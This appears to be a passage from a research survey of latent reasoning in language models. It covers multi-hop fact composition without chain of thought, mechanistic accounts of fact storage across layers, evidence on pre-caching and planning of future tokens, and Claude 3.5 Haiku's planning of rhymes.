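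The choice of facts again affects how the models compare. Opus 4 with filler rose from 31 per cent on the full set to 52 on a subset of better-known facts, while Gemini 3 Pro fell from 60 to 53. Greenblatt tentatively attributes this to Gemini being much better at recalling award winners. Its lead on the full set may therefore come as much from recalling particular facts as from any general skill at combining them.

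Many of Greenblatt's bridge entities are numbers, which makes his questions more like the year questions in SOCRATES than the country ones. Models from 2024 reached only about 5 per cent on the year questions, so Gemini's 46 per cent without filler suggests real progress, although no one has run both sets of models on the same questions.

Models do much better when they can look up the facts in parallel. In January 2023 the researcher Leo Gao predicted that language models would keep struggling to combine facts without a chain of thought. One of his test questions asks for the sum of uranium's atomic number and Euler's age at death. Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro now each answer it correctly in all 128 attempts. A harder version adds Euler's age at death to the number of faces on a cube and asks for the element with that atomic number, which requires another lookup after the addition. Gemini 3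 Pro gets this right 80 per cent of the time with filler, and Opus 4.5 never does.

On a larger set of similar questions, the extra lookup reduced Opus 4.5's accuracy from 85.7 to 7.3 per cent and Gemini 3 Pro's from 89 to 36 per cent. This fits the previous section's account that a lookup that starts late in the network may come after the layers that store the fact.

### Open models, with facts in memory or in the prompt

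Open models remove most of the uncertainty about hidden reasoning, because researchers can run them and see every token they generate. In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) tested 15 open models with 0.8 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, all with reasoning switched off. They built chains of one to six facts from Wikidata, an open database, and used only chains whose facts the model could state individually. They also dropped chains in which Wikidata directly linked two entities that were not neighbours in the chain. This safeguard is weaker than the one in SOCRATES, because two entities can appear together in a lot of text without being linked in Wikidata.

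The largest models from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron families combined two remembered facts in 37 to 64 per cent of cases, and four or more in at most 12 per cent. These results are close to Greenblatt's for closed models, although the questions are more ordinary. One example asks for the birth year of the director of *Jaws*. Llama 3 3B seemed to answer questions of this kind without identifying the director.

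All three models did far better when the prompt supplied the facts. Detkov and colleagues gave every entity an invented name, so that the models could not rely on memory, and mixed in 16 decoy chains. The models still answered every two-hop question correctly and at least 94 per cent of three-hop ones. At six hops, Kimi answered 29 per cent correctly and the others did no better than chance. Greenblatt found a similar advantage when he gave Opus 4.5 tables of all the facts it might need. When the prompt repeated the problem and tables, the model made no mistakes on two-hop and three-hop questions and answered over 75 per cent of four-hop questions correctly. Facts in the prompt, unlike remembered ones, do not have to be stored in the right layers.

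Having the facts in the prompt doesn't always make the task easy. In a second test, Detkov and colleagues listed the connections in a random network of 50 to 60 points and asked for a point exactly two steps from a given one. The same models named a direct neighbour correctly 99 to 100 per cent of the time, but a point two steps away only 9 to 40 per cent of the time. Each relation in the Wikidata chains leads to a single next entity, whereas each point in this network has about three neighbours on average. The answer also must not be a neighbour of the starting point, so the model has to keep track of more than a single bridge entity.

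Models with more limited training failed a much simpler test. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports on models trained from scratch under controlled conditions, the largest with 8 billion parameters and 1 trillion tokens of training text. The prompt lists the birth years of three people and, for each of them, names someone else born in the same year. The model must then give the birth year of one of these other people. None of the models reliably beat the 33.3 per cent expected from guessing, and changing the wording or the architecture did not fix this. The large open models had perfect two-hop scores, so this is the clearest contrast between small and large models in any of these tests, but the large models were also trained differently and probably much more extensively.

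### Mathematics without a chain of thought

Studies of mathematics instead take a model that normally writes out its reasoning, remove that text and make the model answer without it. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) reports that replacing the chain of thought with filler lowered the accuracy of four open reasoning models on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, by 52 to 60 percentage points. On the harder American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), Qwen3-32B lost 82 points on the 2024 exam and 69 on the 2025 exam.

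Larger models solved more of the MATH-500 problems in one pass. They also solved more problems overall, so the number they could solve only with a chain of thought stayed about the same.

*Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) reports a similar pattern. With no reasoning steps, accuracy was around 20 per cent in several languages on MGSM, which consists of school-level word problems. Hidden reasoning seemed to improve in every language as models grew from 7 to 32 billion parameters, but it was largely undetectable on AIME-level problems. The paper concludes that written reasoning mainly brings out an answer the model has already computed. An accuracy of around 20 per cent without reasoning steps doesn't support that conclusion for most of the school-level problems.

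These figures are harder to interpret than two-hop accuracy. Nobody knows how many dependent steps a given model needs for a competition problem, and a model may have memorised the answers to published problems. But a model trained to write at length may score below its ability when it has to answer without written reasoning, because the situation is unfamiliar.

### What the results say about size

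Within the families tested, larger models are usually better at combining facts without writing out their reasoning, and at solving mathematics problems in a single pass. But the gains level off among the largest Llama 3 models, and in the older LLaMA-2 family, larger models were better at the first hop but not the second.

In the Llama 3 and OLMo 2 results, two-hop reasoning improves gradually with model size rather than appearing suddenly. Longer chains can make smooth improvement look like a threshold. Suppose a model has the same chance of success each time it joins one fact to the next. A three-hop question has two joins, so Gemini 3 Pro's 60 per cent on two hops would imply 0.6² = 36 per cent on three, close to the 34 per cent that Greenblatt measured. A model with 20 per cent on two hops would get only 4 per cent on three, which is hard to tell from guessing. But the same calculation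 gives Gemini about 22 per cent on four hops, and it actually scored near chance. Something other than a fixed error rate per step must limit the longest chains, and the number of layers is an obvious candidate. The survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026) notes that hidden reasoning in a standard transformer relies on the network's fixed depth.

None of these studies separates the effect of size from the effects of depth and training. Greenblatt's figures are from January 2026, and Claude Opus 4.5 did worse on his questions than its predecessor Opus 4, so it is risky to guess how later models would do.

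Training can greatly affect two-hop accuracy even when model size stays constant. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, an eight-layer transformer reached perfect accuracy on new two-hop questions if its training had included other two-hop questions that used the second fact. If it had learned that fact only on its own, its accuracy stayed near chance however long training continued.

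## Why small transformers fail to combine two facts they know

The eight-layer transformer could state the second fact when asked directly, so the problem is probably where in the network it could retrieve that fact. The second lookup takes place in the later layers. But when a training sentence states a fact on its own, the model can look it up in the early layers, so training on such sentences doesn't teach it to store a second copy in the later ones.

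### Two-hop questions about an invented world

This explanation comes largely from Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*. They trained transformers from scratch on an invented world, so that no model could rely on earlier knowledge. In the main experiments this world has 2,000 entities with 20 facts each, or 40,000 facts in all. Each fact connects one entity to another through one of 200 relations. Two facts that share an entity form a two-hop fact:

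(h, r₁, b) and (b, r₂, t) imply (h, r₁, r₂, t)

Here h is the starting entity, b is the bridge entity, t is the answer, and r₁ and r₂ are the two relations. The training data contained all 40,000 single facts and a sample of the two-hop facts that follow from 95 per cent of them. The other 5 per cent appeared only as single facts.

The entities in the experiments are arbitrary tokens, but names make the design easier to follow. Suppose the training data includes these six statements:

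- Ada's mentor is Bruno.
- Clara's mentor is Bruno.
- Bruno's home town is Cork.
- The home town of Clara's mentor is Cork.
- Dora's mentor is Emil.
- Emil's home town is Faro.

The model then has to complete "The home town of Ada's mentor is" and "The home town of Dora's mentor is". Neither sentence appeared in training, but the model has learned all the single facts it needs. However, the training sentence about Clara used Bruno's home town as a second hop, while no training sentence used Emil's that way.

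After about 14,000 training steps, the eight-layer model got over 99 per cent of its training examples right. Until then it had answered at most 9.2 per cent of new questions like the one about Ada. Wang and colleagues kept training it, and after roughly 50 times as many steps it answered almost all of them correctly. Researchers call this late improvement grokking. Accuracy on questions like the one about Dora stayed at zero even after 2 million steps. Larger models learned in fewer steps but showed the same pattern.

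The improvement came sooner when the training data had more two-hop facts for each single fact. With 18 two-hop facts per single fact, the model reached 96.7 per cent accuracy on new questions before it had finished fitting its training data. Making the world larger at a fixed ratio did not speed up the improvement or help with questions like the one about Dora. So a model can learn to combine facts without the long delay, though it is unclear whether ordinary text ever has such a high ratio.

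### Where the model keeps its second copy

Wang and colleagues used the logit lens and a form of activation patching to find out how the trained model answers. By layer 5, the activation at the word "mentor" represents Bruno, while the activation at "home town" still represents the relation. The layers above combine the two and produce Cork.

When the model had only memorised its training examples, the bridge entity was already readable at layer 5, but replacing the activation there had little effect on the answer. The effect grew as accuracy on new questions rose. This suggests that the model at first associated "Clara, mentor, home town" directly with Cork and learned the second lookup later.

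Wang and colleagues explain the change by counting the facts each solution must store. There are 7.2 two-hop facts for each of the 38,000 eligible single facts, so a model that memorises everything must store 273,600 two-hop facts and 40,000 single ones. A model that works in two steps needs at most 80,000 entries. Its lower layers store the single facts, and its upper layers store a second copy of those that serve as second hops. Training includes weight decay, a penalty that shrinks the weights and so favours the solution that stores less. Stronger weight decay made the improvement come sooner, as this explanation predicts.

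The same account explains why the model fails on the question about Dora's mentor. Wang and colleagues found that the bridge entity still appears at layer 5 for these questions, so the first hop works. But the upper layers hold no copy of Emil's home town, because no training example required one.

### Why comparisons are easier

Combining facts is much easier when neither lookup depends on the other. To decide whether Ada is older than Dora, a model can look up both ages at once. Wang and colleagues trained the same kind of transformer on such comparisons, with 1,000 entities and 20 attributes. After long training, again, it succeeded even on facts that had appeared only on their own. The lower layers retrieved both values and the upper layers compared them, so the model needed only one copy of each fact. Claude Opus 4.5 likewise did much better on questions it could answer with parallel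 lookups.

In a harder version, the researchers left some entities' attribute values out of the training data, so that the model could only infer them from comparisons with other entities. The small transformer still answered 99.3 per cent of questions correctly. GPT-4-Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, strong models at the time, scored at most 37.3 per cent with the facts in their prompts, where guessing would give 33.3. The comparison favoured the small transformer, which had trained at length on these facts. Even so, its score shows that a small transformer can do a good deal of hidden reasoning when the task doesn't need the same fact in two places.

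### A direct test of the storage explanation

In the invented world of Wang and colleagues, the model failed on questions where both of the facts needed had appeared only on their own, never in a two-hop example. The eight-layer model in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* failed only when the second fact had never appeared in a two-hop example. If it learns that Gina's mentor is Bruno but never sees that fact in a two-hop example, it can still learn to give the home town of Gina's mentor, because other examples have used Bruno's home town as the second hop.

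The model also has to represent Bruno in much the same way whether the question refers to him through Ada or through Clara. To test this, the researchers replaced the layer-5 activation for a bridge entity with one from a different fact that leads to the same entity. Early in training the replacement usually made the answer wrong, but later the answer usually stayed correct. The share of answers that stayed correct rose along with accuracy on new questions.

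When the model recalls a fact it has seen only on its own, the upper layers seem to do very little. The model has found the answer by layer 5, and a linear transformation of the layer 5 activation predicts the final layer's activation almost perfectly. This prediction is less accurate for two-hop questions, because the upper layers still have to combine the bridge entity with the second relation.

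The researchers then trained only layer 5 and above on the facts that the model had failed to use as second hops. They supplied the entity and the relation as internal activations instead of words, and included no two-hop examples. Accuracy on the questions the model had been failing improved substantially. This improvement is the best evidence for the storage explanation, since the extra training changed nothing below layer 5. Sharing weights between the upper and lower layers also helped, both here and in Wang and colleagues' experiments.

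### Sentences and ordinary training

These experiments used bare symbols, but the failure also occurs with English sentences. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) trained small GPT-2-style models on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. For one group of these people, the researchers tried nine ways of adding training text, most of which combined two facts. For the other group, the models saw only single facts.

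The best mixture raised two-hop accuracy in the first group to 76 per cent, on people left out of the later question-answering practice. Accuracy in the second group never exceeded 2 per cent in any condition, even when the model could give 97 per cent of the single facts. Extra sentences that named the intermediate person did not help alone. Accuracy in the first group was 2 per cent with these and 54 per cent with sentences that left the name out. The model seems to learn the hidden step only if the training text requires it.

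Karmim and colleagues suspect that even the successes reflect associations with particular people rather than a general method of combining facts. Consistent with this, three-hop accuracy stayed at 1 or 2 per cent in both groups.

Wang and colleagues also trained their model to predict only the final entity in each example, whereas a real language model learns to predict every token. After the words "Ada's mentor's", a sentence could continue with "home town", "employer" or any other relation. At that position, training therefore rewards the model for predicting a likely relation, but answering a two-hop question requires it to identify Bruno.

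*Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) compared training models to predict only answers with training them to predict every token. With either kind of training, a standard eight-layer transformer correctly answered at most 1.2 per cent of questions whose bridge entity had not served as a bridge in training. Zhang and Chen then designed looped models that could answer such questions. The steadiest design reached a final accuracy of 96 to 100 per cent when trained to predict only answers, but 14 to 86 per cent when trained to predict every token.

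In another of their designs, no longer training the model to predict the second relation raised the best accuracy from zero to between 81 and 98 per cent, although accuracy later fell again. In the steadiest design, the second hop deteriorated under ordinary training while the model could still recall both facts. Ordinary training can therefore make two-hop reasoning harder to retain as well as to learn.

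### Invented facts in Llama 3 and GPT-4o

A small network trained on symbols may not be a good proxy for a model trained on much of the internet. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Owain Evans tested four pretrained models: Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. They invented 693 pairs of facts, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". To teach them to the models, they used extra training with 30 paraphrases of each question and answer. For 450 pairs, the training also included the two-hop question, answered both with and without written reasoning. They kept the two-hop questions about the other 243 pairs for testing.

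The models recalled the single facts and usually answered the test questions correctly when they could reason in writing. Without written reasoning, all four scored at chance level. For Llama and Qwen, the researchers could also check the probability each model gave the right answers. It was about the same as for answers taken at random from other test questions, so neither model rated the right city as even slightly more likely.

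These controls exclude most ordinary explanations of the failure. The models could recall the facts and use them in writing, and had been trained on hundreds of examples of the task. They could not have memorised the combined answer, because the facts were fictional and the two halves appeared in separate documents. But facts learned in a short burst of extra training may not behave like those learned in pretraining. Each bridge entity also appeared in at most one two-hop fact, a far lower ratio than in the successful runs of Wang and colleagues. For the 243 test pairs, no training example used the second fact as a second hop, so these questions resemble the one about Dora's mentor.

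Results were better when the second fact was real. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B on 17 sets of roughly 20 facts about fictional people, such as their favourite programming languages and countries of birth. They then asked, for example, who created a person's favourite programming language. The model answered about 20 per cent of these questions correctly without written reasoning. When asked directly for the real fact, it was right only about 65 per cent of the time, so missing knowledge explains part of the shortfall.

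A shortcut cannot explain this success, because the model had no earlier association between an invented person and the creator of a language. Balesni, Korbak and Evans found the result surprising and did not explain it. The storage explanation would account for it if pretraining had already made the real facts usable for the second hop. The model would then need the invented fact only for the first hop, where a fact seen on its own is enough. They tested this combination of invented and real facts only on Llama 3 8B, so they did not measure the effect of model size.

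Another of their experiments is harder to reconcile with a simple version of the storage explanation. They trained Llama's first 12 layers on the first facts and the next 12 on the second facts, so that the two lookups could happen in the right order. Accuracy without written reasoning did not improve. However, the training also weakened the model's recall of the individual facts, which makes the result less decisive.

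The researchers suggest that the activation representing Hay as the answer to one question may not work for looking up Hay's birthplace. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, the successful retraining supplied entities to the upper layers as activations, whereas here the upper layers learned their facts from ordinary text. The two results are consistent if the upper layers need both a copy of the fact and the ability to retrieve it from the kind of activation that the first hop produces.

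Llama 3 8B also scored above chance when both invented facts appeared in the same training document. This is weaker evidence of two-hop reasoning, because the model could have learned to associate Russ directly with Showing from that document.

### The cost of longer chains

Longer chains of remembered facts need more layers and far more training data. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, GPT-2-style models trained from scratch learned chains of two, three and four hops. The number of layers they needed grew linearly with the number of hops, and the training data they needed grew exponentially. Training on short chains before longer ones reduced the data requirement but did not remove it.

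The number of possible questions grows exponentially with the number of hops. With 20 facts per entity, as in the world Wang and colleagues built, each starting entity has 400 two-hop chains, 8,000 three-hop chains and 160,000 four-hop chains. A model that had to see a fixed share of these chains would soon need an impractical amount of text.

When the prompt supplies the facts, a transformer can in principle follow a chain with far fewer layers. Suppose the prompt lists links from A to B, B to C, C to D and D to E. One round of attention can join each link to the next, which gives A to C, B to D and C to E. The next round can join A to C with C to E, which gives A to E. Each round doubles the distance covered, so a chain of k links takes about log₂ k rounds, or three for eight links.

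This works because every link has its own position in the prompt, and the network can process all positions at once. But in a chain of remembered facts, the model cannot look up the third fact until it has identified the entity that fact is about. The method with fewer layers is also only a possibility, and the small transformer described earlier, which learned to follow links in its prompt, usually advanced one link per layer.

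*Finding the Minimal Parameter Budget for Implicit Reasoning* (2025) proposes a scaling law for how many parameters a model needs to infer missing facts. The models trained from scratch on a network of facts, then had to predict facts they had not seen. The size of the smallest model that could match larger ones, given enough training, grew roughly in proportion to "graph search entropy", a measure of how complex the network of facts is, with at most about 0.008 bits per parameter. The law does not directly predict when a model will answer two-hop questions.

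### Depth, storage or data

Bigger models could do better because they have more layers, store more facts twice, or learn from more varied text. More layers alone are not enough. Karmim and colleagues repeated their baseline test on GPT-2 models with 124, 354 and 774 million parameters, which have 12, 24 and 36 layers in the standard design. All three were correct on at least 93 per cent of the single facts about the unexposed people but on only about 1 per cent of the two-hop questions. Much larger pretrained models can also fail despite their depth, as back-patching repaired many failures even in the 80-layer Llama 3 70B.

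Size may help most directly by adding storage. *When Do Stored Facts Become Available in Looped Transformers?* (Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues, 2026) compared looped transformers with small ordinary ones. When the ordinary models had to memorise facts about 20,000 people, half of the information they could eventually supply was readable by 65 per cent of the way through the layers. With 100,000 people, that point came at 92 per cent. A small network that holds many facts may therefore finish its first lookup too late for a second one. More parameters could allow earlier retrieval and leave room for second copies of the facts, but these models learned only to recall single facts, so the experiment doesn't show that earlier retrieval improves two-hop accuracy.

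The controlled experiments point most clearly to training data. In almost all of them, a standard transformer succeeded only if its training had included combinations that used the second fact or the people involved. The exception was an experiment that retrained the upper layers, which supplied the missing practice directly. Larger models usually train on more text, which is likely to include more facts used in combination. For example, a sentence about the capital of the country where someone was born gives a model practice in using a country's capital as the second fact.

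This could also partly explain why models do much better when the bridge entity is a country than when it is a year. It would fit the finding in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) that pretrained models with only 1 to 1.7 billion parameters could combine about half of 20 well-known pairs of facts.

The most plausible explanation for this evidence is that varied text leads a model to make facts available in its later layers, that a larger model has more room to do this, and that depth limits how many steps a model can chain together. None of these studies varied size and exposure together beyond 774 million parameters. Karmim and colleagues leave open whether long natural documents, in which related facts often appear close together, can have the same training effect as sentences that explicitly combine those facts.

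## Whether language models prepare for words they have not yet reached

Pretraining scores a language model only on how well it predicts the next token at each position, but researchers can often use the model's activations to predict tokens further ahead. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, propose two explanations. Under the first, pre-caching, the model computes something at one position because it will be useful at a later one, even if it doesn't help the current prediction. Under the second, breadcrumbs, the model computes only what helps it predict the next token, and this information happens to be useful later too.

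For example, a model that reads "Madison Square Garden is located in" should predict "New". It probably has to identify New York to do so, and researchers may then be able to read "York" from the same activation, which would be a breadcrumb. But if a model picks a rhyme word before it starts a line of verse, and the rhyme doesn't help it choose the line's first word, the model is pre-caching.

### Training without signals from later positions

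A transformer can learn to pre-cache because errors at later positions affect how it learns to process earlier ones. When the model makes a poor prediction at position 10, training adjusts the weights that produced it. Attention at position 10 used activations from positions 1 to 9, so training also adjusts the way the model computes those. The gradient, which sets the direction of the adjustment, is a sum over pairs of positions:

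gradient = Σ ∂ℓⱼ/∂θᵢ, over all pairs with j ≥ i

Here ℓⱼ is the error at position j, and θᵢ is the weights as the model uses them at position i. The terms with j > i encourage pre-caching. Wu and colleagues removed these terms, a procedure they call myopic training. A myopic model can still read its earlier activations, but training does not adjust them to be more useful later. The myopia gap is the difference in error between a myopic model and an ordinary one, which measures how much pre-caching contributes.

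To check that transformers can learn to pre-cache at all, the researchers designed a task that rewards it. The model reads a series of random numbers x. Usually it only has to output the current number, but with probability p it must instead output a sum over the previous ten:

yₙ = sin(10xₙ₋₁) + sin(10xₙ₋₂) + … + sin(10xₙ₋₁₀)

A two-layer transformer can sum the sines of ten numbers by computing each sine in its first layer, as soon as it reads the number, and adding up the stored sines in its second layer when it needs the sum. Without the stored values, it would have to compute all ten sines at once in a single layer.

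With ordinary training, the model learned to store the sines. At p = 0.3 its error, scaled by p, was 0.003, compared with 1.03 for the myopic model and 1.26 for a model that always outputs zero. The model still computed the sines at p = 0.01, where each has a 90 per cent chance of never being needed. Linear probes could recover the sine of the current number after the first layer. The probes could not have computed it themselves, because a number and its sine have almost no linear relationship in this task.

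Ordinary text gave a very different result. Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, on short passages of 64 tokens. The error was 3.28 with ordinary training, 3.40 with myopic training, and 5.33 for a version that could use only the current token. Access to earlier tokens therefore reduced the error by 2.05 with ordinary training, and the myopic model achieved 94 per cent of that reduction without pre-caching. At this size, breadcrumbs seem to account for most of what earlier activations contribute.

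The researchers also measured how much pre-caching worsens the ordinary GPT-2's current predictions. They trained a new model to make only the current prediction, while supplying it with the ordinary model's activations from earlier positions. Its error was 3.26, so preparing for later tokens raises the ordinary model's error by only about 0.02.

Pre-caching seems to matter more in larger models. Wu and colleagues repeated the comparison on Pythia, a family of open models, at sizes from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The gap grew with size from 70 million parameters upward. They had too little data to train the larger models from scratch, so they started from versions that had already been trained in the ordinary way. Part of the gap may therefore reflect how hard it is to undo learned pre-caching. The passages were again only 64 tokens long, so the experiment can't show preparation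 over longer distances. It also can't show whether the model prepares a particular word, since it could instead be preparing a grammatical feature or a fact.

### Reading the next few tokens from one activation

*Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) tests which later tokens a single activation encodes in GPT-J-6B, an open model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers. Its most successful method takes the activation at "in" from the Madison Square Garden sentence and inserts it into a separate run of GPT-J. The prompt for that run consists of ten vectors trained to bring out information about later tokens. If the model writes "New" and then "York", the activation may have contained the whole name.

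The method predicted the token after the next one with more than 48 per cent accuracy, compared with 20.1 per cent for a baseline that used only the frequencies of token pairs. The predictions were most accurate for activations from the middle layers, whereas the immediate next token was easiest to read at the last layer.

The 48 per cent figure probably overstates how much information one activation generally contains about later tokens. Pal and colleagues tested only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, which favours predictable text. Their method also uses GPT-J's own layers and has "New" in its input when it predicts "York", so some of its accuracy may come from these rather than from the activation. Linear probes, which have neither advantage, scored about 25 per cent at layer 14, only slightly above the baseline.

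Fixed names such as "New York" do not explain the whole result, since accuracy on named entities was similar or slightly lower. But Pal and colleagues did not separate pre-caching from breadcrumbs, and breadcrumbs could account for most of what they found, because identifying a familiar phrase helps a model choose the phrase's first word.

### Predicting features of a whole response

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, looked much further ahead. They trained probes on a model's activations for the prompt, before it had written anything, to predict six features of its response:

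- the length of the response
- the number of steps in a mathematical solution
- the animal that the model would introduce into a story
- the option it would choose after explaining its reasoning
- whether its answer to a difficult question would be correct
- whether its verdict on a statement would match the facts

The probes did better than chance on all six in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They also worked on a second set of prompts for the same task, but less accurately. When asked to estimate the length of their own answers, the models did much worse than the probes.

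Dong and colleagues also tested probes for response length and the choice of animal on models of different sizes from four families, ranging from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Within each family, the probes were more accurate on larger models, but a larger model from one family did not necessarily give better results than a smaller one from another.

A probe may be able to predict some of these features from the prompt even if the model has no plan. A hard mathematics problem usually needs more steps than an easy one, so a probe that detects difficulty can predict the length of the solution. Difficulty also helps predict whether the answer will be right. Larger models may represent the prompt in more detail, which would make the probes more accurate even if the models planned no more than smaller ones. Dong and colleagues call the results evidence of planning, but leave open whether the activations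 the probes read influence the response.

Hanna and Ameisen, who count something as a plan only if it causes the later word, tested whether models plan which animal to introduce in a story. They gave models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for one more sentence that introduced an animal. Their probes predicted the animal fairly well in Llama 3 8B, with F1 scores (a measure of accuracy in which 1 is perfect) of 0.6 to 0.7 at nearly every layer. The probes scored close to 0.6 on Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, and below 0.5 on the other Qwen3 models.

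They then patched the last token of the prompt, in every layer, with activations from a prompt that had produced a different animal. Each patched model switched to the other prompt's animal in fewer than 10 per cent of cases and usually kept its original animal.

The result shows that the information the probes read at the last token had little influence on the choice. It does not rule out planning, because the patch left earlier tokens unchanged and the model could still have used the original story or a plan stored at another position. Hanna and Ameisen also note that the words before the animal rarely prepared for it. In one continuation the model wrote "a small, curious fox", but that description would fit many other animals.

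### Probes on general text

As a control for their rhyme experiments, Ma and Rui tested whether probes could detect upcoming words in ordinary writing, which should be possible if models routinely plan exact words well in advance. They had three models continue 1,200 passages from the Pile, a large collection of general text, and trained linear probes to predict the tokens the models wrote. Accuracy fell steadily for tokens further ahead. At eight tokens ahead, it was no better at any layer than predictions based only on how common each token was.

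In the couplets, the rhyme word also came about eight tokens after the newline on average, but probes at the newline predicted it far better. So a model seems more likely to carry information about a distant word when the text limits what that word can be.

Pal and colleagues looked no more than three tokens beyond the next one, so the two studies are compatible. Ma and Rui's control doesn't rule out that models represent some information about distant text, such as the topic of a coming sentence, without representing its exact words.

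### Why training on correct prefixes can prevent planning

Ordinary training may fail to teach planning even when a task requires it. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) demonstrated this with a simple route-finding problem on a star graph, in which several separate paths lead out from a central point. For example, one path might run S, A, B, C and another S, D, E, F. The prompt lists the connections in random order and gives S as the start and F as the goal. The model has to write the route S, D, E, F.

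The only difficult step is choosing D rather than A. A model can make this choice by tracing the path back from F through E to D. After choosing D, each point has only one onward connection, so the model can look up the rest of the route in the list.

The model is trained with teacher forcing, which means it always receives the correct answer up to the token it has to predict. To predict E, it receives S and D and only has to look up where D leads. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from its trainer. Once the model has learned the shortcut, predicting E and F no longer trains it to trace the path back from the goal.

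The model still has to learn to choose D, but now it gets feedback only on that token. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that this makes tracing back very hard to discover. If the path has l steps and each could use any of C operations, there are Cˡ possible combinations. One wrong operation generally gives the wrong first point, so the model gets no credit for getting the rest right.

In their experiments, models reached 100 per cent accuracy on training data of up to 200,000 graphs, but on new graphs of the same shape they did no better than choosing a path at random, which gives about 20 per cent accuracy when there are five paths. This happened with small transformers trained from scratch, the pretrained GPT-2 large, and Mamba, which is not a transformer. The models that took less compute to train showed no grokking even after as many as 500 passes through the data.

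To confirm that the models used the shortcut, Bachmann and Nagarajan gave them a randomly chosen first point. On most kinds of graph, the models then followed the path from that point to its end almost every time, whether or not it led to the goal.

Even small models could learn the task when they wrote the route in reverse, from goal to start. This confirms that the first point was the obstacle, but reversal also removes the need to plan, because each step becomes a single lookup. A better test of the explanation keeps the original order and replaces the correct answer in the model's input with copies of a meaningless token. Models trained this way learned to find the route on some of the easier graphs, and in the case the researchers examined most closely, they learned the later points first. In most cases, however, they could not learn even the training examples. *The Mystery of the Pathological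 Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) notes this inconsistency and therefore treats the role of teacher forcing as a hypothesis.

The star graph shows that next-token training can fail to produce planning, but not that it always fails. A later section describes transformers trained on graph search, which are a useful comparison. Bachmann and Nagarajan suggest, without testing it, that stories could pose a similar problem, since an author may have to decide a character's history before writing the conflict that depends on it.

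### Later tests and reinforcement learning

More recent work suggests that how far ahead a model encodes information depends heavily on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) compresses a model's activations before the output layer into a code, then measures how much information the code carries about later tokens. For text generated by a formal grammar, this information was mainly about the next few tokens and declined steadily with distance. On a path-finding task, the activations carried comparatively more information about tokens further ahead. This was true of models trained to predict one token at a time as well as models trained to predict several at once, so the next-token objective does not by itself prevent a model from encoding information about later tokens. Like a probe, though, this measure cannot show whether the model uses the information.

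Teacher forcing also creates a mismatch between training and use. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) notes that a model that never learned to predict the crucial early token will probably get it wrong when it writes on its own, which can lead to further errors. Because of this mismatch, Hanna and Ameisen conjecture that reinforcement learning puts more pressure on a model to plan. If a model writes "a" during reinforcement learning when the next word should be "accountant", it has to use a different noun or make a grammatical mistake, either of which could lower its reward. Ordinary training penalises the wrong article only once, because the training text then supplies "an".

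It is less clear that rewarding the model for reaching the goal would help with a problem like the star graph. Ordinary training already shows the model which first point is correct, and the reward doesn't show it how to trace the path back from the goal.

Hanna and Ameisen compared Qwen-3 models before and after instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to follow requests. The versions without instruction tuning were slightly better at choosing between "a" and "an", so further training does not always improve planning. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. To do that, researchers would need to test the same model before and after reinforcement learning alone, on tasks where an early word depends on a later one.

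## How Claude 3.5 Haiku chooses a rhyme before writing the line

Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans ahead when it writes a rhyming couplet. It picks the rhyme first, then writes a second line that leads up to it. They had expected it to write the line word by word and, at the end, pick a word that both rhymed and made sense. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, they had set out to show that the model did not plan.

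In the main example, Claude has to complete a rhyming couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Choosing the most likely token at each step, it continues with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". An important part of the attribution graph for "rabbit" lay at the newline that ends the first line, before Claude had written any of the second. If Claude had improvised, the graph should have shown features for the rhyme and features for the meaning coming together at the last word.

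### From "grab it" to "rabbit"

The main path through the graph has four steps:

1. Features active at "it", the end of the first line, activate features for rhymes in "eet", "it" and "et".
2. The rhyme features activate features for possible last words, including "rabbit" and "habit", at the newline.
3. When Claude reaches the end of the second line, the "rabbit" features at the newline activate "say rabbit" features there.
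4. The "say rabbit" features raise the probability that Claude writes "rabbit".

Other features in the full graph favour words with an "ab" sound, so the rhyme matches "grab" as well as "it".

The "habit" features are active at the newline even though the line ends in "rabbit", so Claude has more than one candidate rhyme before it writes the line. Lindsey and colleagues see this as a sign of planning rather than prediction, because the model represents several possible endings and favouring one changes what it writes. They think more complex plans must work differently, since a fixed set of features could not include one for every possible plan.

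The graph also contains a late-layer feature that makes "rabbit" less likely and the fragments "ra" and "bit" more likely. Lindsey and colleagues often found similar features, including one that makes "Austin" less likely on the Dallas prompt. They suspect these features adjust the model's confidence but are unsure of their exact role.

### Changing the planned word

The researchers tested the graph by changing features in Claude itself. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features at the newline, Claude wrote a line ending in "habit". When they injected a "green" feature found in a different poem, it wrote a sensible line ending in "green". They also suppressed the features for the rhyme sound and injected features for other sounds. The features at the newline strongly affected the probabilities of the last word.

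The "green" result is hard to explain by improvisation. "Green" does not rhyme with "grab it" and has no obvious connection with a hungry man, so a model that chose its last word only when it reached the end of the line would be very unlikely to choose it.

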